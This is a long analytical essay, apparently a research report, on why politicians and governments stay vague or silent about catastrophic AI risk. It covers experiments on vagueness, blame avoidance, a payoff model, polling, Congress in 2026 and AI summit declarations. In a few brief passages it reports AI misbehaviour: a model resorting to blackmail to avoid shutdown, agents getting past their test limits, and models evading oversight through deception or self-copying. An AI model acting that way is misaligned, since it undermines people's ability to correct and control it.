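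Most of the gain came from the candidate's own party. When their party's candidate was vague, 7 of the 14 respondents who would otherwise have voted for the other side switched back, and only 1 of 100 loyal voters defected. That is a net gain of about 5 points, though it is based on only a few people. Among supporters of the other party, vagueness won four votes and lost four. The researchers also asked respondents to guess where a vague candidate really stood. Partisans placed their own party's candidate about a third of a step closer to themselves than the midpoint of the range, but did not place the other party's candidate significantly farther away. This fits Eisenberg's point about leaders whom listeners already trust.

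People who said they avoided risks were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate when there were no party labels, which supports Shepsle. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also about 9 points less likely to choose that candidate, though this estimate is less certain. Few voters can be extremely sure which AI policy they want, which should help a vague minister. But attitudes to risk cannot be the whole explanation. Some respondents faced a precise candidate who stood exactly where they did, at the midpoint of the vague candidate's range, so they could only lose by gambling. A quarter of them still chose the vague candidate without party labels, and 40% did with them. Some of these choices were surely mistakes, but Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that other respondents may have valued flexibility for its own sake.

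The experiment is weaker evidence about AI than its results might suggest. Its vague candidates always gave a range of positions that covered less than half the scale, while Lord Wood's "serious risks" had no such limits. Politicians are rarely that vague about taxes. Of the 429 statements about tax levels that the researchers examined from the American presidential and vice-presidential debates of 2007 and 2008, 48% were precise and only about 1% left it unclear whether the candidate would raise or lower the tax. The researchers suspected that voters who accept moderate vagueness might reject a completely vague candidate, but they did not test this. Also, no one in the experiment attacked the vague candidate the way Mondale had attacked Hart.

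Real candidates may gain less from vagueness than invented ones. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* reports a survey experiment on Kamala Harris, whose healthcare position was unclear during the 2020 Democratic primary. Vagueness gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals, made some respondents less favourable to her than to Elizabeth Warren, and hurt her against Donald Trump. In a laboratory election in *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022), however, vague platforms were popular, especially with voters far from the centre when the other candidate was a known centrist. This roughly fits Shepsle's gamble, since those voters have least to lose by rejecting the centrist.

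These experiments give politicians a modest reason to be vague. Vagueness wins them few votes and sometimes none, but moderate vagueness seems to do them little harm, and that may be enough for a politician who values freedom in office.

### Avoiding blame

Office-holders have to think about more than votes. An official who is vague about a catastrophic risk may later have to explain why thousands of people died, which a candidate who is vague about taxes usually does not. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians are more anxious to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to claim credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a policy takes £100 from one person and gives it to another, the first is likely to be angrier than the second is grateful, so the politician responsible may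 lose support.

Blame avoidance means choosing words and actions mainly to escape blame if things go wrong. Weaver described several ways politicians can do this, including keeping an awkward issue off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and joining the popular side once it is clear which side that is. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) explain that, in this literature, office-holders avoid blame because it threatens what they want from a career in public service. Christopher Hood, who published a book on the subject in 2011, is their source for the distinction between "blame makers", who do the blaming, and "blame takers", who receive it.

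Hood divided blame avoidance into three broad kinds: influencing how people see an event, shifting responsibility to others, and choosing policies or procedures that are hard to fault. A government dealing with AI can use all three. Its ministers can talk about growth, which makes any harm look like a side effect of something good. They can rely on voluntary commitments, which leave the companies responsible for their own testing. They can wait for a scientific consensus, as Bouverot wanted to, which makes it hard to accuse them of ignoring the evidence.

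None of this proves that they are avoiding blame, because consulting experts before acting is usually good government, and the companies do know most about their own systems. The motive is clearer when an official gives up credit to avoid blame. Weaver thought politicians often do this, surrendering powers that could have made them popular because the same powers could make them responsible for a failure.

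Fear of blame would matter less if voters rewarded politicians for preventing disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, such as making buildings safer before a storm. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Politicians who spent money only where it won votes would therefore spend too little on prevention.

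There are innocent explanations for this. Families see a relief cheque but not a flood that was prevented, and preparedness spending was small enough for many voters to have missed it. A finding about storms and floods may also not carry over to AI, with which voters have much less experience. If it does, the effect should be at least as strong, because people in a flood-prone county know that floods happen, while a minister who helped to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to persuade voters that the danger had been real.

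In survey experiments on how executives respond to crises, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found that leaders may benefit politically from accepting responsibility instead of avoiding it. This gives a leader a reason to be frank after an AI disaster, but no reason to raise the alarm beforehand, when there is nothing yet to take responsibility for.

### An illustrative example

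A small model with invented numbers shows how these incentives could affect an official who cares only about their own reputation. Let p be the chance of a serious AI disaster during the official's term. The official can warn the public, reassure it or stay silent, which here includes making statements too vague for anyone to hold against the official later. Each choice earns or loses points depending on whether a disaster occurs.

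| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | −10 |
| Reassure | −100 | +2 |
| Stay silent | −40 | 0 |

Officials who warn of a catastrophe look alarmist if nothing happens. Those who reassure the public gain a little approval if their term is quiet, but a disaster ruins their reputation. Those who say nothing are also blamed for a disaster, but less, because journalists have no mistaken reassurance to quote.

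On average, warning scores −10(1 − p), reassurance scores 2(1 − p) − 100p, and silence scores −40p. Silence beats reassurance when p is above about 3% (62p > 2) and beats warning when p is below 20% (50p < 10), so it is the best choice between those values. At 10%, silence loses 4 points, compared with 8.2 for reassurance and 9 for warning.

These probabilities could be realistic. Hinton's 10% chance of extinction within a decade would come to about 5% over a five-year term if the risk were spread evenly, and the chance of smaller disasters would add to that. An official who accepted Hinton's figure could still do best politically by saying nothing.

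If the warnings had been public and loud, people would ask after a disaster why the official ignored them. Suppose this raises the blame for silence from 40 to 90, with the other numbers unchanged. Silence then beats warning only if p is below 10%, and beats reassurance only if p is above about 17%. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so silence is never best. Reassurance is best when p is below about 11%, and warning is best when p is above that.

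Loud warnings therefore push officials to state a view, but not all the same view. Two leaders who put the risk at 8% and 14% would both have kept quiet before, and would now contradict each other in public. This is at least consistent with the opposite turns that Trump and Burnham took in autumn 2026, although either may simply have said what he believed. The change is also rather sudden. When the blame for silence is 80, officials who put the risk between about 9% and 11% still stay silent, but when the blame rises above about 83, none do.

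A much worse disaster would reduce the blame for both reassurance and silence if it left few people alive to assign blame or destroyed the institutions that hold officials to account. Halving the original figures, to 50 for reassurance and 20 for silence, widens the range in which silence is best to between about 6% and 33%. An official who put the risk at 25% would have warned the public under the original figures but would now say nothing. Extinction most deserves a clear warning, but it would leave no one to assign blame, so reassurance is best for the official whatever the probability. The official gains 2 points if the danger passes and loses nothing if it doesn't.

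The result depends heavily on how much a false alarm hurts the official. If a warning that came to nothing lost the official only 2 points, with the other figures unchanged, silence would be best only between about 3% and 5%. The model probably overstates how well officials do by warning, since it assumes that those who warn escape blame entirely. Voters might well be furious with a leader who saw a disaster coming, said so and did nothing about it.

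The model leaves out sincere belief, party pressure and duty. Many officials reassure the public because they think the danger is remote, and some who say nothing have no idea how large it is, whereas the official in the example always knows p. A minister whose leader has promised an AI boom may lose far more than 10 points for giving a warning, and may lose them at once instead of at the end of the term. Some officials will tell the public what they know, whatever happens to their careers, because they think it is their duty.

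The example also leaves out the harm itself, because this official cares about the disaster only for the blame that follows. Suppose instead that the official counted the harm as a loss of 1,000 points and thought a warning would prompt enough precautions to cut the risk from 10% to 9%. The warning would then reduce the average loss by 10 points, about twice what the official gains by staying silent.

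## Pressures particular to AI, and other explanations for reticence

Politicians have reasons to be vague about any awkward subject, and AI gives them several more. Governments want the investment it brings and are afraid of losing to China, and many of them depend on a few American companies for the technology. An official who mentions extinction may sound like a crank, and anyone who takes the official seriously will ask what the government is doing about it. These pressures could silence someone who believed the warnings, but plenty of officials probably don't believe them, or don't know what to believe.

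### Growth, China and foreign companies

Politicians are open about wanting growth. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, has co-sponsored a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, so he evidently takes the danger somewhat seriously. But when Coxon's warning reached Congress in September 2026, Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

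Companies encourage this attitude. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says that technology firms often lobby British MPs about the benefits of AI. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a non-profit that also lobbies MPs and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In the United States, investors and companies are putting up to $200 million into two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. According to García Martínez's later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the super PACs aim to unseat politicians they consider unsupportive of AI development. Candidates might avoid being targeted by saying little about AI, though the donors care about regulation and may not mind what anyone says about extinction.

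In May 2026 the companies' objections helped stop an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. President Trump was about to sign it, with chief executives invited to the ceremony, when a senior adviser and some technology executives objected and the signing was called off, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Trump was already reluctant to regulate AI, so it is hard to say how much the executives changed his mind.

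The race with China is also partly about growth. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "business strategy" at a conference covered by Axios (2025). Others in Washington describe it as a matter of national survival. A reporter for Fortune (2025) heard a great deal about supremacy over China at two AI events there, but nobody at either event seemed worried that a new Anthropic model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

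An official who thinks the country must win the AI race finds it awkward to admit that the technology might kill everyone, because the admission is an argument for slowing down. When Trump was asked about extinction, he spoke of the danger of not winning. Vice-President JD Vance was more forthcoming when an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* quotes his reply: "The honest answer to that is that I don't know." His reason was that China might carry on. Vance at least accepted the question, so fear of China does not force anyone to be silent. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. In September 2026 he proposed a binding treaty with Beijing and international inspections, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*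 (2026).

Governments outside the United States have the added problem that they control neither the companies nor the rules. In June 2026, American action took Anthropic's models offline after a falling-out with the company. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order, while sources for Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed poor communication. A minister in London or Berlin would have noticed that a quarrel in Washington could decide which AI models were available at home, which is a reason to avoid offending either the companies or the White House. The episode shows that these governments are dependent, but not that dependence has made any minister hold back. Britain depends on American models as much as most countries do, and Burnham gave his warning anyway.

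### The "doomer" label and the duty to act

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. ControlAI met this stigma when it asked British parliamentarians to sign a statement that began with the experts' warning about extinction. Staff and MPs who saw an early version said nobody would sign it because of the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

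The pace at which parliamentarians signed is better evidence of stigma than the early refusals. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. The next thirty or forty came steadily, and after that each one took less effort. The number of colleagues who had already signed should matter little to a parliamentarian who only lacked information, but a great deal to one who was afraid of looking odd. Some of the acceleration, though, came from supporters introducing the campaigners to their friends.

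Stigma can also lead officials to say different things in private and in public. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported in 2025 that some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it. He also described a dinner at which the other guests, encouraged to speak their minds, mentioned only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official they were trying not to alarm replied that superintelligence could end up "wiping us completely off the map", and that this could start within three years. Soares had an interest in promoting his book and could not name the official, and a politician may praise a guest's book without agreeing with it. His anecdotes suggest that some officials are more candid in private, but do not show how common this is.

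By September 2026, people who doubted warnings of AI catastrophe may have begun to face stigma, as those who made them did. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility, but asked for anonymity.

Officials also seem to find some words safer than others. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He did not mention extinction or say how likely a loss of control was.

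An official who makes a statement like Kyle's can expect to be asked what the government is doing about the risk. A British parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez's explanation of the danger to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single legislator can press a bus company to run more services but can't do much about superintelligence. An official who put the chance of extinction at 10% and then proposed a consultation would look either dishonest or negligent. Officials can avoid this by not giving the estimate.

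Soares thinks this mismatch has already hurt his own side. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. Soares argued that people who truly expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports, so politicians concluded the bill was about something else. A friend who had helped write it thought a milder bill might have survived. Soares admits that the episode supported both views equally well.

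The duty to act will deter only officials who expect someone to hold them to it, and some politicians don't seem to feel it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the experts' extinction warning in a speech in September 2023. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

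### Why public worry has not become pressure

One might expect voters to do that, since many say they are worried. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, with a margin of error of about three points. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

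The same blog describes Public First's newer poll for Politico, conducted on 13–15 September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned. Of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain of it. SmarterArticles treats this as a rise since 2025, but the two results don't show how much opinion moved, because "moderate risk" is easier to agree with than "somewhat likely". Wording matters a lot. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about misinformation.

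These polls measure what people think, but politicians respond more to salience, meaning how much an issue affects voters' judgment of them. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, which people buy every week. In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about sixteen national problems, and healthcare came top. AI was not on the list, so respondents could not choose it. SmarterArticles' argument that its absence is a sign that AI does not trouble people much is therefore weak.

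Politicians' campaign messages about AI are a better guide. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said Democrats should campaign on the industry's political money and on data centres, and should protect workers and children (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). He did not mention extinction. He had good reason to mention workers, because Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

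A voter can sincerely fear extinction and never act on it. The YouGov question had no date, so some of the 53% may have been thinking of a risk several generations away. If both candidates in an election are vague, a worried voter can't choose between them on this issue. Many people also like chatbots, and 85% of users in the 2025 survey found them at least somewhat helpful. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to carry on, but respondents had no chance to vote for a pause.

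Organised groups can put pressure on officials even when most people do nothing, but for years the AI safety movement mostly worked behind the scenes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement*. About 300 people came to a London march in February 2026 that the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. By early 2026, some 30,000 people had used ControlAI's website to send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States. That is about one in ten thousand adults in the two countries. But an MP with four staff notices a few dozen letters about the same thing, and García Martínez says that these emails made the issue more prominent for MPs.

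### Congress in September 2026

Campaigners had been meeting people in Congress for more than three years before Coxon resigned. Orpheus recounts in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that a campaigner held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Other lobbyists soon made the opposite case. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had months of conversations with IBM and its allies and then said in 2024 that more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous.

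The campaign grew much larger after mid-2025. By March 2026 ControlAI (2026) had briefed more than 90 congressional offices. Soares worked with Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, on a bill to fund research into the threat. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, uses the title of Soares's book to sum up the danger. Other campaigners tried to reach the public by sponsoring social media posts, recruiting influencers and running an eight-week fellowship for online creators (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders.

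On the right, a group called Humans First got more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to sign a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists, whose movement has long funded work on AI risk, had a role in the group's origins. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this led some of Trump's allies to suspect the group was a front for wealthy donors.

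Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced on 3 September that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause frontier development. That was five days before Coxon's post, so the campaign or their own convictions had already prompted them to act. Most of their colleagues spoke up only after the post. Within three days of it, dozens of members had called for urgent action. They were mostly Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, demanded details of the Hugging Face incident and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators with Hinton and two other researchers.

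In 2025 Texas senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put America behind China. By September 2026 he was working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites people close to the negotiations who said no other bill had a chance before 2027.

Far more members were now willing to speak, but those who controlled the timetable did not hurry. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the elections. Mike Johnson, its Republican speaker, planned to use some of that time for a bill about data centres. Democrats mostly talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won. The campaign probably explains why bills and willing sponsors were ready when the alarm came, and Coxon explains the timing, but neither had much effect on the leadership.

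By late October, much of the irritation in Washington was with the people giving the warnings. Curi reported that lawmakers and White House advisers considered AI leaders a political liability, and that even officials who favoured AI wished the founders would "shut up and just build their products ... safely". Executives promised prosperity while also warning of disaster, sometimes in the same appearance. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces". Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complaining of "panic-inducing commentary".

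The phrase "please shut up" in the headline is Axios' wording, and none of the politicians quoted by name said it. Their complaints also differed. Moreno thought the executives were frightening people, while Khanna accused them of asking the world to accept some bad outcomes and said billionaires can't be trusted to keep people safe. Administration officials had a more specific complaint about Anthropic. Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published an account the following evening. The company says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete, but one official said it had been "hiding the ball".

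Anthropic proposed a safety bill that defined an AI catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. This was a rare attempt to quantify the term, and it drew a backlash even though California and other states have similar provisions. An official who saw that backlash would have another reason not to name a threshold.

Curi's sources mostly discussed how voters received the warnings and said little about whether the warnings were true. This is some evidence of political calculation. But the article was about politics, so her sources may have just been answering her questions. Some of them were also annoyed for reasons unrelated to extinction.

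### If officials are not calculating

The most direct way to find out what officials believe would be to ask legislators and ministers, in a confidential survey, how likely they think a catastrophe is. Researchers could then compare the answers with what the same people say in public. Campaigners' anecdotes are a poor substitute, since they cover only officials who agreed to a meeting. Still, there are at least four innocent explanations for reticence, and each would lead to different behaviour.

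**Some officials don't believe the danger is real**, so they see no reason to issue a statement about it. Many have had little contact with AI that would suggest otherwise. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she briefed knew AI mainly through occasional use of chatbots. One staff member said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian was confident that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would step in. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) reports that an AI policy adviser said in June 2025 that Congress generally did not believe companies that claimed to be working on superintelligence. Better-informed officials who doubt the danger can point to sceptical researchers, and to insiders who have been saying since 2023 that superintelligence is imminent.

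Officials who don't believe in catastrophic AI risk should say the same thing in private as in public, and they should not take precautions against it. The official at Soares's dinner spoke differently in private, but that is only one case. The Trump administration's actions also fit poorly with disbelief. It opposes AI regulation in principle but keeps intervening case by case, which Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called a "shadow AI policy". However, the administration may be worried only about hackers, which would be consistent with dismissing extinction.

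ControlAI's briefings are better evidence of why parliamentarians stay quiet. One in three of those it had briefed by May 2025 signed its statement, and by early 2026 about one in two had. If they had been hiding a belief for political reasons, a 45-minute meeting should not have changed much. More likely, many had never thought about the subject. But the briefers also showed them a list of Nobel laureates who had signed a similar warning, which made it safer to speak, so stigma may have played a part too.

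**They have no number they could defend.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because they are personal judgements expressed as numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-understood physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no settled theory. An official who accepts this argument has equally good reason to avoid repeating Hubinger's 10% and to avoid calling the risk negligible.

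Such an official could still say what was missing. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, told Politico in 2024 that he was unconvinced by calls to crack down on advanced AI, and that he could not legislate until he knew which danger a law was supposed to prevent. By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had got past their test limits, he was promoting the kill-switch bill with Moran. Whether or not that incident persuaded him, he had named a condition and his position did change, as we should expect of someone whose doubt is honest. Politically calculated doubt would look more selective. Forecasts of growth from AI are also very uncertain, and an official who quotes them freely but rejects every estimate of the danger as unscientific is applying an inconsistent standard.

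**They think present harms matter more.** People are already losing work to AI, and strangers are using it to make fake sexual images of women and girls. These harms have identifiable victims, and legislators know roughly how to write laws against them. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute has also called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. A minister with a small staff and one bill a year might sensibly use that bill to address harms that have already happened.

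An official who thinks present harms matter more than catastrophic risk can say so in a sentence, and it would be popular. This opinion therefore explains ministers who openly rank the problems better than it explains vague ones. When Narayan answered a question about existential risk by talking about chatbots and illegal content, the government was taking powers over both, so his concern about them was more than a debating tactic. But he did not say that they mattered more, and an official who brings up present harms only when asked about extinction is probably deflecting. Concern about present harms also need not compete with concern about catastrophe. García Martínez reports that deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt the existing law and to ask for a deeper understanding of AI.

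**Officials suspect that extinction talk serves the industry.** Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In 1953 cigarette executives met in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives found a better tactic, talking about possible future disasters while politicians were trying to regulate discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped. In Kayser-Bril's view, the scare made present harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they were building. He doubts that they planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed it was working. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving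 the World From AI* (September 2026), Wimbish and Dayen suggested a newer motive, that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money so fast that they might want a slowdown for financial reasons.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of warnings that benefit AI companies, but a warning can be true even if the industry profits from it. The industry is also divided. IBM lobbied against the idea that advanced models are especially dangerous, and one super PAC that opposes regulation has raised $125 million, according to Qureshi. If companies' interests are a reason to discount the warnings, they are also a reason to discount the reassurances.

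Officials who distrust AI companies also have little reason to be vague, since attacking technology billionaires wins votes in both parties. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans plainly called the warnings a money grab. If distrust explains officials' reticence, they should want evidence from people with nothing to sell and want someone other than the companies to test the models. Hawley's demand that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face incident fits that pattern. Officials who call the warnings a sales pitch but leave safety testing to the companies do not seem to distrust them very much.

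## How summits and strategies moved from risk to opportunity

An official can leave AI risk out of a speech without many people noticing, but governments usually publish a statement at the end of a summit, which anyone can compare with the previous one. The AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced joint statements between November 2023 and February 2026. The governments at Bletchley Park warned of catastrophic harm, but most of them later endorsed the New Delhi statement, which contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety".

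### Framing and how it differs from ambiguity

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the best-known definition of framing in a 1993 article. He described it as picking out some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent, so that people lean towards a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. For example, a newspaper could blame a factory closure on cheap imports, which makes tariffs look like the answer, or on bad management, which doesn't, and every fact in both versions could be true. Entman also thought that omissions matter as much as what a writer includes.

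His four elements fit the first and last summit texts well. At Bletchley, the problem was a new kind of powerful model whose abilities nobody fully understood. Harm would come from misuse or failures of control, the companies building the models bore a special responsibility, and the remedy was testing, research and cooperation. In New Delhi, the problem was that many countries could not get AI or use it well. They lacked affordable computing, good internet connections and trained people. Fairness required sharing the benefits with everyone, and the remedy was shared tools and training.

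An official who presents AI as an opportunity may speak clearly without addressing how dangerous it is, for example by explaining how small firms can start using it. Listeners then have to notice what is missing and ask about that, because asking what the official meant, the usual response to a vague answer, does not help. Opportunity framing is also harder to catch than deflection, because an official can only deflect a question that someone has raised, while the host of a summit decides which questions go on the agenda.

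### The four summits

The table shows how often three words occur in each text. The counts include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not "safe" or "safeguard". They leave out titles, headings and lists of signatories. The table also covers two statements by the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, rich democracies.

| Text | "risk" | "safety" | "opportunity" |
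|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Seoul, leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Seoul, leaders' statement on safety science | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers' statement | 22 | 19 | 0 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G7 leaders, October 2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| G7 leaders, June 2025 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The three Seoul texts are together more than twice as long as the Bletchley declaration, which inflates their totals. Length does not explain the zeros for New Delhi, since that declaration is about three-quarters as long as Bletchley's.

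Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and discusses health, education and food security before any danger. Its strongest sentence says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or unintentional. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also named problems of control. The declaration describes how harm could arise but gives no likelihood beyond the word "potential", and no threshold, so governments could comfortably sign whether they thought the danger was remote or close.

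In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration and an annexed statement about the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement the next day. All three are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders did not mention catastrophic harm. They presented safety as one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity, so the change of emphasis arguably began in Seoul, only six months after Bletchley.

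The ministers, by contrast, wrote of "severe" risks, a milder word than "catastrophic", but they described the danger much more exactly. They said a severe risk could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. It could also come from a model that gave meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

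The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has no sentence about catastrophic harm and no thresholds. The only "risks" it mentions are those AI poses to the integrity of information. Half of its uses of "safety" are in a sentence commending the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. The summit's French organiser thought there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

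Both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did China. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "safe", "harm" or "danger", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. It comes closest to a warning in a passage on secure and trusted AI, where the governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley they had written that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The similar wording suggests that the New Delhi sentence was adapted from the Bletchley one or a later version of it. The newer phrase, "security aspects", is vague enough to cover either a runaway AI system or a stolen password.

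A revised draft dated 10 February, nine days before the governments met to adopt the text, already lacked the two words, so nobody cut them at the last minute. That draft, which is nearly identical to the final version, survives as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper for national delegations. If an earlier draft contained the words, the comments on it would show which government wanted them removed.

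"Opportunity" also became rarer at the summits, so it did not replace "risk". The New Delhi declaration expresses optimism through other words, such as "benefits", "promise" and especially "potential", which appears five times. Four of those uses concern the good that AI could do, and the fifth refers to "security aspects". At Bletchley, governments had used "potential" for benefits, misuse and catastrophic harm alike. Counting only "opportunity" would miss this change in language. It would also treat the New Delhi declaration's one use of the word as a slogan, when it appears in a list of things AI might help people obtain.

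### The G7, Vance and Britain

The G7 leaders made a similar change in less time. Two days before Bletchley, G7 (2023) leaders stressed AI's "innovative opportunities" and then recognised "the need to manage risks". They endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, the main product of what they called the Hiroshima AI Process. In June 2025, G7 (2025) leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", most of which concerns getting governments and small firms to adopt AI. The only "risks" in it are disruption and exclusion, which poorer countries fear if the technology passes them by. (One of its five uses of "opportunity" concerns equal opportunity in scientific education, which has little to do with AI.)

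The leaders still referred to the Hiroshima process in 2025, but for a different purpose. In 2023 they called on developers to apply its code as a way to manage what their systems might do. Two years later they wanted to draw on the process to increase "business and consumer confidence and trust in AI adoption". In Entman's terms, the definition of the problem changed from unsafe systems to something closer to hesitant customers, though neither statement is especially hard to understand.

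The shift was uneven, though. According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, G7 leaders made 24 commitments on AI at their 2018 summit, 21 of them about risks. They made a total of two over the next four years, then six in 2023 and 25 in 2024. Donald Trump was US president in 2018 and, in the group's words, "fully on board".

Frontier AI returned to the agenda at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders cited the rapid advance of frontier models. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks", and the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, adds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined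 a working session, and that the leaders agreed to share data and support impartial evaluations of AI models. Days earlier, Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave the other members a new reason to care. But the statement treats frontier AI as a matter for banks and cyber defence, and mentions neither mass death nor loss of control.

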